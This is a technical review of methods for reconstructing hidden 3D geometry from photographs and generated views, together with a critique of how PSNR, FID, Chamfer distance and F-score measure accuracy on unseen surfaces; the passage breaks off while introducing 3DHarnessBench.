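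The table gives separate scores for the visible surface and for all surfaces together. The evaluation first fits each prediction to the true depth with one scale and one shift, so the Chamfer distances are not in metres.

| Test scenes | Method | Chamfer, visible | Chamfer, all | F-score, visible | F-score, all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Furnished synthetic rooms | LaRI | 0.027 | 0.058 | 0.86 | 0.67 |
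| Furnished synthetic rooms | World Tracing | 0.009 | 0.022 | 0.99 | 0.90 |
| More varied scenes | LaRI | 0.043 | 0.087 | 0.76 | 0.56 |
| More varied scenes | World Tracing | 0.028 | 0.075 | 0.87 | 0.65 |

World Tracing's error over all surfaces is 2.3 times its error on the visible surface in the furnished rooms and 2.7 times in the varied scenes. The error over all surfaces includes the visible layer, so the error on hidden surfaces alone must be even higher. Over all surfaces, World Tracing's error is 62% lower than LaRI's in the furnished rooms but only 14% lower in the varied scenes.

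The scoring also favours generators, because Zhang and colleagues ran each generative method eight times per photograph and reported the result closest to the true geometry. In the room with 60:40 odds, a single draw is right 52% of the time, but at least one of eight draws is right 99% of the time. LaRI gives one answer per photograph, and a user without a scan cannot tell which of eight answers is most accurate. The comparison between generators is fairer because each gets eight attempts. On 100 single objects, World Tracing's error was 0.021, against 0.048 for SAM 3D and 0.057 for Trellis.2.

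A Chamfer distance can also understate errors on hidden surfaces. *What's Behind the Couch?* (2021) points out that a model could miss the second surface on every other ray with little effect on its score, because points from neighbouring rays fill the gaps. The paper therefore scores each ray separately.

### Hidden sides written as programs

*SCENEANYTHING* (Xue, Hadadan and colleagues, 2026) reconstructs scenes from video and uses programs to fill in the hidden sides of objects. The reconstruction part of Lyra 2.0 estimates the camera positions and depth, and language-model agents then write a program for each type of object in the 3D software Blender. A program for a building has parameters such as height and window spacing, which the agents fit to the video frames. The same program also builds the sides that the video never shows, and the system records them as inferred.

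One example is a video of the Winter Palace embankment in Saint Petersburg, filmed from a boat. It shows only the river fronts, so the roofs, courtyards, rear walls and the city behind them are inferred. Xue and colleagues render the scene with measured objects in blue and objects with inferred parts or detail in orange. From the land side, almost everything is orange. A warp-and-inpaint scene lacks this information unless the program keeps the masks from step 2. The colours apply to whole objects, however, so a building with a measured front and an invented back is entirely orange.

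Xue and colleagues' system assumes, roughly, that the back of a building resembles its front. That is reasonable for a palace, less so for a shop with a glazed front and a loading yard behind it. They do not compare the inferred sides with real ones. They score each new view by comparing its image features with those of the most similar video frame, which they say measures similar content and not geometric accuracy. Their system scored 0.53, and the best of three other methods scored 0.38. Using the program for a house's front to build its back probably helps this score, because it makes the back look like something in the video. Six of the ten test scenes came from generated videos, so they had no real hidden sides.

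Separate agents judge each revision of a scene by comparing renderings, and irrelevant details can affect their verdicts. When Xue and colleagues compared two versions of the vegetation in differently finished scenes, all 18 verdicts favoured the version with the richer background. The verdicts reversed when both versions were placed in the same scene.

### Stray holes and protrusions

Some invented geometry is easy to spot, such as the holes and protrusions that *Dehallu3D* calls hallucinations. They appear when a system generates a single 3D object from one photograph. Many such systems first generate a few widely spaced views of the object (four in *Dehallu3D*) and then fit a mesh to them. *Dehallu3D* attributes the defects to inconsistencies between these views.

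To address this, it renders depth maps of the mesh from 72 positions around the object, 5° apart, and penalises differences between neighbouring maps. Because all the maps come from one mesh, they cannot contradict each other, so the penalty in effect discourages shapes whose depth changes abruptly when the camera turns slightly, such as spikes. A second penalty smooths the depth but is weaker where the colour changes sharply, to preserve real edges.

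On scanned household objects, the Chamfer distance was 0.0202, measured in units of the side of the box that each object fits into. The best of six other methods reached 0.0214, so the improvement is about 6%. Without the two penalties, the distance was 0.0245. Spacing the views 10° apart gave 0.0213, and 3° gave 0.0203. The paper suggests that the 3° spacing smooths away real sharp features, but the difference between 0.0203 and 0.0202 is too small to support an explanation. Each score covers the whole object, so the scores don't show how much of the improvement is on the unseen sides.

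*Dehallu3D* also introduces the Outlier Risk Measure, a score for stray geometry. It combines how isolated points are from their neighbours with how poorly a neural network reproduces the shape after compressing it, and averages the worst cases. Because the calculation never compares the shape with the real object, a smooth back of the wrong shape can score well, and a toy car's real aerial could count as a defect.

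## Training a scene model on generated views

A system can also generate only pictures, add them to the photographs and fit one scene model to the whole collection. If a generated picture shows a wall that nobody photographed, fitting gives that wall a position in space.

### The repair-and-refit loop

Early systems of this type, such as ReconFusion, ran their diffusion model at every fitting step, which is slow. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *DIFIX3D+*, run theirs only now and then, and report a speed-up of more than ten times. They call the repair network Difix and the whole loop Difix3D. For the room with the cupboard, it would run as follows:

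1. Fit a scene model to the photographs.
2. Move a virtual camera a short way from the nearest photograph towards the position where a new view is wanted, and render the scene model from there. The rendering has fog, gaps and floating fragments.
3. Give Difix the rendering and the nearest photograph. It returns a clean picture.
4. Add the picture to the training images and fit for another 1,500 steps.
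5. Move the camera further and repeat.

The small moves keep most of each rendering reliable, so Difix has less to fill in. When Wu and colleagues instead added all the repaired views at once, PSNR hardly changed (from 18.08 to 17.97 dB), but FID, where lower is better, rose from 63.8 to 75.9.

Difix adapts an image model that removes noise in a single step. It takes the faulty rendering as input in place of a noisy image, and a noise level on a scale up to 1,000 controls how much the network changes. At 600 the network removed the defects but also altered what the picture showed, and at 10 it left most defects in place. Wu and colleagues chose 200. A similar network trained at 1,000 had an LPIPS distance of 0.381 from the true images, against 0.319 at 200. They attribute the larger distance mainly to generated pixels that contradict the ground truth. No single level can be right everywhere,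 because a floating fragment and a real lamp can look alike in a poor rendering.

### One loss for photographs and generated images

Let $R(c)$ be the scene model rendered from camera $c$, $I_k$ the photographs and $\tilde I_j$ the generated images. Refitting minimises

$$\sum_{k}\,\lVert R(c_k) - I_k\rVert \;+\; \lambda \sum_{j}\,\lVert R(c_j) - \tilde I_j\rVert .$$

The two sums have the same form. A generated image, like a photograph, enters as a grid of colours with a camera position, and a mismatch with either moves the splats in the same way. The only difference is the weight $\lambda$, which applies equally to every pixel of every generated image.

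Suppose one photograph shows a dark poster with a brightness of 0.2 on the visible wall, but three generated views show plain wall there, with a brightness of 0.9. If the point has the same colour from every direction and $\lambda = 1$, minimising squared error gives the mean, 0.725. Minimising absolute error, the main part of the usual splatting loss, gives the median, 0.9, so the poster disappears from the scene model. *ConFixGS* (2026), a method for driving scenes, set the weight to 0.3 when it ran Difix3D+ for comparison. Under absolute error, the photograph then outweighs three generated views but not four, and the loop adds more generated views in every round.

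Rendering the finished model from the photograph's own camera would reveal the missing poster, though not a false wall behind the cupboard.

### When generated views disagree

Suppose one generated view shows a flat wall behind the cupboard, with a brightness of 0.9, and another from almost the same position shows the shaded far side of an alcove, with a brightness of 0.3. A half-transparent wall at 4 m, with the alcove's far side behind it at 6 m, renders as 0.6 in both views. This splits the error between them, and averaging depth along the ray gives 5 m. The fit can also put a fragment close to one of the cameras, where it matches that view but floats in mid-air in all the others.

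Smaller disagreements between views can duplicate or blur a surface. If one view places a wall at 4 m and another at 4.12 m, the scene model may contain two parallel sheets or one thick, blurred one. *World Reconstruction From Inconsistent Views* makes such errors visible by estimating depth for each frame of a generated video and merging the points. In one garden scene, the merged points contain several copies of the same windows and slides.

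The test that Wu and colleagues ran on 12 real captures shows what refitting does to the images.

| Version | PSNR (dB) | LPIPS | FID |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radiance field from photographs only | 17.29 | 0.402 | 134.7 |
| Each rendering repaired, no refitting | 17.40 | 0.300 | 49.9 |
| Repair-and-refit loop (Difix3D) | 18.08 | 0.328 | 63.8 |
| Loop, then a repair of each final rendering (Difix3D+) | 18.32 | 0.279 | 49.4 |

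Repairing the renderings without refitting the scene model to them gives sharp pictures that flicker as the camera moves. Refitting raises PSNR by 0.7 dB but worsens LPIPS and FID, as one would expect if the scene model averages repaired views that differ. Wu and colleagues attribute the remaining blur to slight inconsistencies between those views and to the limited detail a scene model can hold. Their scores exclude regions that a visibility map marks as invisible, so they probably provide little information about surfaces that no input photograph shows.

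### When they agree on something false

Errors shared by all the generated views are harder to spot than disagreements between views, which leave visible damage in the scene model. If every generated view shows a flat wall at 4 m, the loss falls almost to zero and the model contains a clean, solid wall, even if the real room has an alcove there.

The loop produces this agreement. Five independent draws from the 60:40 odds would all show the same room only 9% of the time. In the loop, the first repaired view goes into the scene model, so the next rendering shows its wall, and the repair network is likely to keep it. Later views agree with the first because they are derived from it. The room they agree on is therefore no more likely to be right than a single draw, which is right 52% of the time.

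Small defects can grow in the same way. Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *HAD*, followed two such loops, Difix3D and the video-based GenFusion, through repeated repairs and found that small floating fragments and slight distortions became obvious false objects. The diffusion model replaces a fragment with something plausible, often borrowed from a reference photograph, and refitting makes it part of the scene. A pale smudge in front of a wall might become a lampshade, which the model would then sharpen in the next rendering.

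### An extra repair at render time

Difix3D+ runs Difix once more on each finished rendering, which takes 76 milliseconds per image. The result never goes back into the scene model, so this step can change the picture but not the surfaces. Vuong and colleagues tested both versions on 20 DL3DV scenes.

| Method | 3 photographs, PSNR / LPIPS | 6 photographs, PSNR / LPIPS | 9 photographs, PSNR / LPIPS |
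|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian splatting | 10.97 / 0.567 | 13.34 / 0.498 | 14.99 / 0.446 |
| Difix3D | 12.85 / 0.557 | 14.84 / 0.462 | 16.76 / 0.399 |
| Difix3D+ | 12.37 / 0.512 | 14.41 / 0.400 | 16.39 / 0.330 |

With three photographs, the extra repair improves LPIPS from 0.557 to 0.512, but PSNR falls from 12.85 to 12.37 dB, which is 12% more squared error. Both metrics change in the same directions with six and nine photographs. LPIPS, like PSNR, compares each image with the real photograph, so the improvement reflects more than general realism. The textures are probably closer to the real ones, while individual pixels are less accurate.

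In tests by Wu and colleagues, the extra repair improved both measures, and PSNR on their own DL3DV scenes rose from 17.80 to 17.99 dB. They used a cluster of neighbouring cameras per scene instead of three to nine photographs, and left out invisible regions. Sharpening a mostly correct rendering can reduce its error, but with three photographs much of the rendering is already wrong. According to the supplement to *DIFIX3D+*, the method struggles where the first reconstruction has failed entirely.

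The two groups also differ on consistency. Vuong and colleagues show examples in which the extra repair amplifies differences between views. Wu and colleagues measured the share of frame pairs whose matching points fit one camera geometry. That share rose from 0.260 to 0.265 under their strictest threshold and fell from 0.792 to 0.788 under their loosest, and these changes are too small to settle the question.

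### Scoring and masking generated pixels

If some generated pixels are wrong, the program can leave them out of the loss. Liu and colleagues train a network to find them. They run the Difix3D loop on scenes with nine input photographs and collect repaired images from positions where a real photograph also exists. The network takes a repaired image and the three nearest input photographs, and learns to predict how far each repaired pixel is from the real one. It compares the views using a frozen part of LVSM, the network that predicts new views directly. During refitting, the program masks the pixels with high predicted error. The method also makes several repairs of each view, each guided by a different photograph, and fuses them into one image.

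When the LVSM part was trained from scratch instead, the scorer's average error rose from 0.043 to 0.054, and the PSNR of the final scene models fell from 22.13 to 21.60 dB. Comparing views therefore seems to be the difficult part of the task. The same scorer, without retraining, raised GenFusion's PSNR from 20.57 to 20.80 dB, which is about 5% less squared error. The *HAD* project page also shows the scorer flagging errors in images from SEVA, and concludes that it detects conflicts between views rather than patterns specific to one generator.

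Liu and colleagues define hallucinations as artifacts that contradict the input views. Their scorer's training target is broader because it counts any difference from the real photograph, including wrong guesses about hidden areas. For the wall behind the cupboard, the scorer can at best learn that guesses about such areas are often wrong. A repaired image showing a flat wall gets the same score whether or not the real wall has an alcove, because the scorer's inputs are identical in both cases.

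*PR-IQA* (Choi, Lee and colleagues, 2026) separates the pixels of a generated view that can be checked against a photograph from those that can't. A network estimates the 3D position of each pixel, and the program uses these positions to project features of a nearby photograph (numbers that summarise each small area) into the generated view. Where the two images overlap, the similarity of their features gives a quality score. A second network, trained on generated images whose real counterparts are known, extends this partial map of scores to the rest of the image.

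In the reconstruction test, each scene has five photographs, and ViewCrafter generates five candidates for every new view. The program keeps the candidate with the best average score and masks the lower-scoring half of its pixels. The table gives PSNR in decibels.

| Training images | Mip-NeRF 360 | Tanks and Temples | RealEstate10K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five photographs only | 16.08 | 15.30 | 16.39 |
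| With generated views, unfiltered | 16.18 | 15.77 | 16.94 |
| With generated views, filtered by PR-IQA | 16.76 | 16.24 | 17.72 |
| With generated views, filtered using the real photographs | 17.18 | 16.78 | 17.83 |

On Mip-NeRF 360, unfiltered views raised PSNR by only 0.1 dB, and LPIPS worsened from 0.415 to 0.453. Filtering added another 0.58 dB. The last row gives a useful upper limit on the gain from filtering, because it uses the same procedure with scores computed from the real image at each position, which a user would not have. PR-IQA achieved about half of that possible gain on the first two datasets and most of it on the third.

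Removing the partial map lowered the correlation between predicted and actual quality on Mip-NeRF 360 from 0.56 to 0.42, while removing the photograph as a separate input lowered it only to 0.54. So most of the useful information comes from the overlap, where generated pixels can be checked against the photographs. Elsewhere the score is a learned guess, and a neat generated wall that continues a well-matched one is likely to score well.

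The fixed threshold is crude because it discards half of each image, whatever the image's quality. In the published formula, the mask applies only to the colour error, so the structural-similarity term, which has a weight of 0.2, still includes the rejected pixels.

### Fixing the geometry first

Masks act on images that have already been generated. Another approach is to constrain more of the geometry before using generated images. *ConFixGS* conjectures that Difix3D+ goes wrong in sparse driving scenes because repaired images begin moving the splats before the photographs have constrained them. It checks each repaired pixel by projecting it into other views, then uses the resulting confidence to limit how far existing splats move and how many new ones are created. *Sparse-to-Complete* (2026) instead changes the generator, steering it step by step towards images that agree with one another.

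Ni and colleagues tested the steps of G4Splat on Replica, a set of digital indoor rooms. Adding a generative prior alone improved the rendered images but did little for the geometry, which they describe as an ambiguity between shape and appearance. Fitting planes to flat surfaces such as walls and floors removed floating fragments and improved the geometry significantly, with or without the generative prior. The system then uses this geometry to identify which pixels are really unseen, choose new camera positions that cover whole planes, and keep colours consistent between views, and each of these steps helped further.

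This is good evidence that generated images cannot replace geometric constraints. But planes are a prior too. A plane fitted to the visible wall on both sides of the cupboard passes behind it at 4 m. This gives the generator the right scale and a surface that can keep all the views consistent, but the plane is off by 2 m if there is an alcove behind the cupboard.

### Telling the repair network which frames to trust

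FixAnything, a system by Vuong and colleagues, applies its trust mask before generation. It uses Wan2.1, a large video model, to process all 61 frames of a rendered video at once. The mask assigns each frame a 1 if its camera position is that of an input photograph and a 0 otherwise. The system stacks the compressed rendering, the mask and the noise as channels of one input. Training adjusts less than 1% of the model's parameters. With six photographs, training on only 20 pairs of faulty and real videos gave 16.70 dB, compared with 17.65 dB for 500 pairs.

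The mask improves the result by 1.3 dB. Some clean frames look like mildly damaged ones, so without the mask the model cannot reliably distinguish them and repaints both. The damage also spreads between frames. When the model removed the wet-floor sign from frame 30, frame 40 lost real content as well. The mask reduces contradictory content and lets the trusted frames supply texture and layout to their neighbours. It applies to whole frames, so a rendering from just beside a photograph's position gets a 0 even if most of it is correct. No trusted frame shows the wall behind the cupboard.

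With three photographs, FixAnything reached 15.18 dB starting from splats, 15.74 dB from a mesh and 15.52 dB from a sparse point cloud that left most of each frame empty. The starting scene model apparently contributes little beyond the camera path and a rough layout. Vuong and colleagues suggest that fitting a radiance field or splats first may be unnecessary.

All three results are at least 2.3 dB better than Difix3D's, but FixAnything outputs a video, not a scene model. Vuong and colleagues leave refitting a scene model to future work. Without a shared scene model, nothing forces the frames to agree. Vuong and colleagues reduce the inconsistencies with preference training that rewards videos from which software can recover the camera path.

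### The street lamp

*World Reconstruction From Inconsistent Views* deals with the disagreement between frames during reconstruction. It applies a separate smooth deformation to each frame's points to line them up with the other frames, and penalises large or uneven bending. It then fits splats to the aligned points. Before comparing a rendering with a frame, it bends the scene into that frame's distorted version, since a direct comparison would pull the surfaces out of alignment again.

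On 16 generated scenes, the method scored 79.3 for 3D consistency and 86.6 for colour agreement between frames. The best of the other methods reached 69.7 and 71.6. The paper avoids PSNR against the input frames because a model that reproduced their inconsistencies exactly would score best. The scenes have no ground truth, so the scores do not measure geometric fidelity.

The alignment can correct an object that shifts between frames, but it can't remove one that should not exist. For example, it leaves intact the street lamp that a video model added when the camera returned to a place, because the lamp's position is consistent across the frames that show it. Fitting one static scene to every frame then makes the lamp a permanent part of the scene.

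The paper suggests detecting and rejecting outlier frames, which would remove the lamp if only a few frames showed it. If the camera stayed longer on the second visit, the frames without a lamp would be the outliers, and the program would discard the earlier version of the place. A majority of generated frames isn't evidence of what was there, because it depends on how long the camera stayed. If an earlier frame is a real photograph, a program could give it priority over any number of generated ones, but only for the part of the scene that the photograph shows.

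## Measuring accuracy against a known scene

Researchers test systems against ground truth because the number of generated frames that show a street lamp cannot establish whether the street had one. They compare generated images with held-out photographs, and reconstructed surfaces with laser scans or the original files of synthetic scenes.

### Image scores

PSNR, the peak signal-to-noise ratio, starts from the mean squared error. If $x_i$ is pixel $i$ of the generated view and $y_i$ is the same pixel of the photograph, both on a scale from 0 to 1, then over $N$ pixels

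$$\text{MSE} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i}(x_i - y_i)^2, \qquad \text{PSNR} = 10\log_{10}\frac{1}{\text{MSE}}.$$

PSNR is infinite when two images are identical. This can happen when a test paints the background one fixed colour, so *NVS-HO* (2026), a benchmark of handheld objects, caps the score. PSNR ignores how errors are arranged. On a brightness scale of 0 to 1, a view that is 0.1 too bright everywhere scores 20 dB. An otherwise perfect view that is missing a white lamp also scores 20 dB if the lamp filled 1% of the frame and its pixels are now black.

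SSIM, the structural similarity index, compares small windows of the two images by their mean brightness $\mu$, their variance $\sigma^2$ and the covariance $\sigma_{xy}$ between them:

$$\text{SSIM} = \frac{(2\mu_x\mu_y + c_1)(2\sigma_{xy} + c_2)}{(\mu_x^2 + \mu_y^2 + c_1)(\sigma_x^2 + \sigma_y^2 + c_2)}.$$

The small constants $c_1$ and $c_2$ prevent division by zero. The final score is the average over all windows and equals 1 for identical images. SSIM penalizes lost texture more than PSNR does, but a correct texture shifted by a few pixels scores poorly in every window.

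LPIPS sums the weighted differences between the features that a pretrained network computes from two images. Like a perceptual loss, it does not measure any error that leaves those features unchanged.

FID compares two collections of images. A network turns each image into a list of features, and a program computes the mean $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$ of the features for the real images ($r$) and the generated ones ($g$):

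$$\text{FID} = \lVert\mu_r - \mu_g\rVert^2 + \operatorname{Tr}\!\left(\Sigma_r + \Sigma_g - 2(\Sigma_r\Sigma_g)^{1/2}\right).$$

FID does not pair outputs with scenes, so shuffling the pictures among the rooms would leave it unchanged. Stern and colleagues object that scores of this kind do not account for the source photograph or the change of viewpoint, "rewarding realism over correctness". They also object that PSNR, SSIM and LPIPS penalise valid alternatives.

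In *Benchmarking Image Similarity Metrics for Novel View Synthesis Applications*, Wickrema, Leary and colleagues (2025) deliberately degraded images to test how similarity scores responded. They cropped 1 to 10 pixels from each edge of about 2,000 photographs to imitate a slightly wrong camera position. PSNR and SSIM fell sharply, although people would hardly notice the change. They also blurred photographs of buildings at 20 levels of severity, and PSNR, SSIM and LPIPS all dropped at the mildest levels and then barely changed. They recommend DreamSim, a newer learned score that fell steadily with blur and reacted least to cropping.

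DreamSim's tolerance suits someone who wants to recognise a building, but makes it less suited to measuring geometry. In a view half a metre from the input camera, a wall placed at 4.4 m instead of 4 m shifts by about 11 pixels, so a score that tolerates 10-pixel shifts comes close to tolerating this error.

### PSNR and FID in opposite orders

*GeoWorld* (Wan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compares systems that generate a video from one photograph and a camera path. On 100 clips from RealEstate10K, a set of house-tour videos, PSNR and FID ranked the four earlier systems in exactly opposite orders.

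| Method | PSNR (dB, higher is better) | FID (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Hunyuan-Voyager | 14.85 | 52.32 |
| See3D | 14.60 | 38.25 |
| ViewCrafter | 14.37 | 32.35 |
| FlexWorld | 14.28 | 30.56 |

Blau and Michaeli's trade-off between accuracy and realism would produce this pattern. But four methods will fall into exact reverse order by chance one time in 24, and the top and bottom PSNR scores differ by only 14% in squared error. The reversal did not repeat on Tanks and Temples, where Hunyuan-Voyager had the worst FID and only the third-best PSNR of the four. GeoWorld scored a PSNR of 17.28 dB and an FID of 31.00 on RealEstate10K, so the earlier systems had room to improve on both measures at once. The table is better evidence that the choice of score can determine which method ranks first than that these systems had to give up accuracy for realism.

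The ranking also depends on what is scored. Hunyuan-Voyager ranked first of the four by PSNR, but it fell to third, at 13.52 dB, when Wan and colleagues fitted splats to each generated video and scored renderings of the resulting scene models. See3D led with 14.67 dB.

### Distances between surfaces

Geometry scores compare two sets of points, $P$ sampled from the reconstructed surfaces and $G$ from the true ones. Let $d(p, G)$ be the distance from a point $p$ to the nearest point of $G$. The Chamfer distance averages these distances in both directions:

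$$\text{CD} = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{p \in P} d(p, G) + \frac{1}{|G|}\sum_{g \in G} d(g, P)\right).$$

The average over $P$ grows when the model contains surfaces that the real scene lacks, and the average over $G$ grows when the model is missing real surfaces. Some papers report the sum of the two averages instead of half the sum, and some square the distances, so Chamfer distances from different papers are rarely comparable.

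The F-score uses a threshold $\tau$, such as 10 cm. Precision is the share of reconstructed points within $\tau$ of the true surface, recall is the share of true points within $\tau$ of the reconstruction, and

$$F = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}.$$

With a threshold of 10 cm, a wall 11 cm out of place scores the same as a wall 2 m out of place. The Chamfer distance is larger for the second wall, but averaging over all points can hide large errors. If 2% of a room's points are 2 m out and the rest are exact, the one-way average is 4 cm, the same as if every surface were 4 cm out. Neither score measures colour or whether the nearest point belongs to the right object.

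### What alignment hides

Photographs alone do not determine a scene's scale, and a 3D generator may return an object facing any way, so most tests align the reconstruction with the ground truth before measuring accuracy. *ReconPlusGen* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) rescales each predicted object and fits it to the true one with ICP, a procedure that repeatedly matches nearest points and shifts the shape to bring them together, starting from four orientations. *3DHarnessBench* (Liu, Gong and colleagues, 2026) centres both shapes, scales each to a sphere of radius 1 and keeps the best of 24 rotations, which are all the ways of turning a cube onto itself. *3DCodeBench*, which supplied its test objects, tried only four. Trying more rotations can lower the measured distance but never raise it, which is one of several reasons the two benchmarks' scores differ.

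After an alignment that corrects scale, rotation and position, a cupboard reconstructed at half its size, lying on its side and 3 m from its true position can score perfectly. That is harmless for someone who will place the cupboard in a video game by hand, but a robot needs its true size and position, which the score doesn't measure.

Alignment can also spread an error from a hidden surface to a visible one. Suppose a model reproduces the front of the half-metre-deep cupboard exactly but places the hidden back 50 cm too far away, making the cupboard 1 m deep. Aligning the centres of the two shapes leaves the front and back each 25 cm out. Ignoring the sides, the average distance stays the same but the average squared distance halves, and the result no longer shows that the visible part was correct.

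One remedy is to score placement separately. *SAM 3D* (Chen, Chu et al., 2025) does this for objects in real photographs. On the paper's own test set, the model's rotations were off by 21° on average, and the overlap between predicted and true bounding boxes was 43% of their combined volume. A shape score computed after alignment would not have measured these placement errors.

Tests of generated images face the same problem with the camera. For systems that receive a single photograph, *GeoNVS* (Kang, Shin et al., 2026) tries a range of units for the camera's movement. If a test then keeps the unit whose image best matches the real view, the test gives the system information that a user would not have.

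### How the F-score rewards guessing

Suppose the photographs show half of a surface. One program reconstructs that half perfectly and leaves the rest empty. Its precision is 1 and its recall is 0.5, so its F-score is $2 \times 0.5 / 1.5 = 0.67$. A second program reconstructs the same half perfectly and invents the other half, 40% of which is correct. Its precision and recall are both $0.5 + 0.5 \times 0.4 = 0.70$, so its F-score is also 0.70, higher than the first program's even though most of the invented half is wrong.

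If a share $q$ of the invented half is right, the F-score is $(1+q)/2$, which exceeds 0.67 once $q$ is above a third. More generally, if the photographs show a share $v$ of the surface and the invented part has the same area as the real hidden part, guessing pays when

$$q > \frac{v}{1+v}.$$

The break-even point is 17% for $v = 0.2$ and 47% for $v = 0.9$. It is always below 50%, so a program whose guesses are right half the time always scores higher by guessing. Publishing precision and recall separately would reveal the trade-off, since in the example precision falls from 1 to 0.70 while recall rises from 0.5 to 0.70.

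A scene that cannot exist can even have a higher average F-score than one that can. Suppose the hidden half of a scene could have either of two equally likely shapes with the same area. A program that outputs one of them gets an F-score of 1 or 0.5, which averages 0.75. A program that outputs both, superimposed, has a recall of 1 and a precision of two thirds, so its F-score is always 0.80.

In the *ReconPlusGen* tests by Liu and colleagues, guessing improved the score. They compared F-scores on 300 objects for DP-GS, which fits splats to photographs and cannot complete unseen regions, and a version of the generator Trellis that accepts several photographs.

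| Photographs | DP-GS (reconstruction) | Trellis (generation) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.593 | 0.931 |
| 8 | 0.925 | 0.952 |
| 16 | 0.967 | 0.940 |
| 24 | 0.964 | 0.901 |

Trellis could not have reached 0.931 with mostly wrong guesses, so its prior was useful for these objects. The loose threshold of 0.1 also raised its score. If the test objects fill the same box as the training objects, from −1 to 1, that threshold corresponds to 10 cm on a cupboard 2 m tall. With 16 photographs there was little left to guess, and DP-GS, which followed the photographs, did better, although it was also given the true camera positions.

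The F-score and the Chamfer distance can also rank systems differently. With two photographs, the earlier system ReconViaGen had a slightly better F-score than ReconPlusGen (0.952 against 0.946) but a worse Chamfer distance (0.062 against 0.056).

### Scoring seen and unseen pixels separately

A single score for a whole image combines how well a system reproduces what the photographs show with how well it guesses the rest. *Monocular Dynamic View Synthesis* (2022), a study of reconstruction from one moving camera, proposed scoring only the pixels that the training images had shown adequately. Its masked LPIPS distance can be artificially low when little of the image remains, because the program blacks out the unseen pixels in both images before comparing them. Masked scores also give a system no credit for completing a scene. *Reconstruct, Inpaint, Test-Time Finetune* (2025) makes this criticism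 of a test in which its own generative method performs only about as well as methods that model visible content alone.

Kang and colleagues score the seen and unseen parts of each new view separately. Their method, GeoNVS, adds geometric guidance to SEVA, a camera-controlled diffusion model. To build the masks that separate the two parts, they estimate 3D points from the input photographs with a network called VGGT and project the points into each new view. Pixels where a point lands count as seen, and the rest count as unseen. The table gives PSNR in decibels for each group.

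| Method | Mip-NeRF 360 | DL3DV | WildRGB-D |
|---|---|---|---|
| SEVA | 13.85 / 13.01 | 15.68 / 16.90 | 15.53 / 15.79 |
| Difix3D | 12.92 / 11.82 | 16.11 / 17.29 | 11.07 / 11.36 |
| GeoNVS | 15.11 / 14.07 | 18.11 / 18.98 | 17.33 / 17.51 |

On DL3DV and WildRGB-D, all three methods score higher on the unseen pixels, which should be harder. Unseen areas may contain more sky and plain wall, where almost any guess is close in colour. Textured areas that the photographs show are easy to misplace by a few pixels, which lowers PSNR sharply. The masks are also estimates, so some "unseen" pixels may belong to surfaces that appear in the photographs but where VGGT placed no point. The two columns for a dataset therefore cannot be compared with each other, although methods can be compared within a column.

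Within the unseen pixels, GeoNVS beats SEVA by 1.06, 2.08 and 1.72 dB, which corresponds to 22% to 38% less squared error. Kang and colleagues conclude that geometric guidance from the visible part helps the model extend the scene into unseen areas. This is plausible because surfaces such as walls usually continue beyond what is visible. But GeoNVS also follows the requested camera path more closely, with an average position error of 13 cm against 20 cm on DL3DV, so some of the gain may come from more accurate camera placement, which improves both seen and unseen areas.

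The Chamfer distance reported for SEVA and GeoNVS compares 3D points reconstructed from the generated video with points reconstructed from the real one. The same program reconstructs both sets, so the distance does not reveal errors that the program makes on both videos. On Mip-NeRF 360, the two methods tie at 0.07, although their PSNR differs by more than 1 dB.

### What a score on the unseen part can mean

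A score on a single room is weak evidence of a method's accuracy on the wall behind the cupboard, because the photographs fit a flat wall and an alcove equally well.

Over many rooms, the score measures how well the system's usual outputs match the test set. At the 60:40 odds of a flat wall over an alcove, a system that always returns a flat wall is right more often than a perfect sampler, even though it never produces an alcove. Ranking systems by accuracy in unseen regions therefore favours typical answers over a faithful spread of possible ones, and a different mix of test rooms could reverse the ranking.

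Weather forecasters have a score for predictions that come as a spread, the continuous ranked probability score. It needs several outputs for the same input. With $X$ for the true depth and $\hat X, \hat X'$ for two independent outputs, it is

$$E\,|\hat X - X| - \tfrac{1}{2}\,E\,|\hat X - \hat X'|,$$

and lower is better. The first term is the average error and the second gives credit for spread. In the rooms, the system that always returns a flat wall scores $0.4 \times 2 = 0.80$ m. The perfect sampler scores $0.96 - 0.48 = 0.48$ m, and a sampler with 80:20 odds scores 0.56 m. No other odds do better than the true 60:40. A test of this kind costs several runs per scene and still needs many scenes, but it would reward a system for being uncertain to the right degree, which PSNR, Chamfer distance and F-score applied to one output cannot do.

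### Reference shapes that are guesses themselves

All of these scores depend on accurate ground truth. The file for a synthetic room contains the exact geometry of every hidden surface. A laser scan is accurate where the beam reached but has no data elsewhere. For everyday objects in ordinary photographs, there is usually no record of the hidden sides.

Chen and colleagues built a test set for this last case, SA-3DAO, with 1,000 objects ranging from household items and animals to churches and ski lifts. Professional 3D artists modelled each object from the same photograph that the systems receive. The paper calls the result an "expert human upper bound". The artists could base the visible side closely on the photograph, but they had to infer the back. That inference is often safe for a mug or a church, but less so for a machine whose back has its own fittings. A system that correctly guessed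 an unusual back would lose points if the artist had modelled a plain one.

SAM 3D does best on this set, with a Chamfer distance of 0.040, against 0.084 for the next best of six other systems. Its F-score at a strict threshold of 0.01 is 0.234, against 0.163. Much of the lead probably comes from better shapes in cluttered photographs, where the other systems struggle. Some of it may come from matching artists' habits, since SAM 3D's training included other shapes made by artists. If two artists modelled each photograph independently, the distance between their versions would show how far a reconstruction can differ from the reference on the hidden side without being wrong.

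The same comparison shows that a score computed without ground truth may barely separate systems that differ in geometric accuracy. Chen and colleagues used a neural network to measure how similar each 3D output was to its input image, on a different set of images that has no reference shapes. SAM 3D scored 0.371 and the original Trellis 0.370, although Trellis's Chamfer distance on SA-3DAO is more than twice as large. The images in the set without reference shapes show isolated objects, which are easier to reconstruct, so the two systems may perform more similarly on them.

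### Plausible objects that miss the target

*3DHarnessBench*, by Liu and colleagues, has complete ground truth because its 100 target objects are 3D models. Seven AI agents, each using a different vision-language model, tried to reproduce every object by writing a Blender program. They had increasing access to the target: one image, four images, a camera they could steer, and finally a full view with measuring tools.

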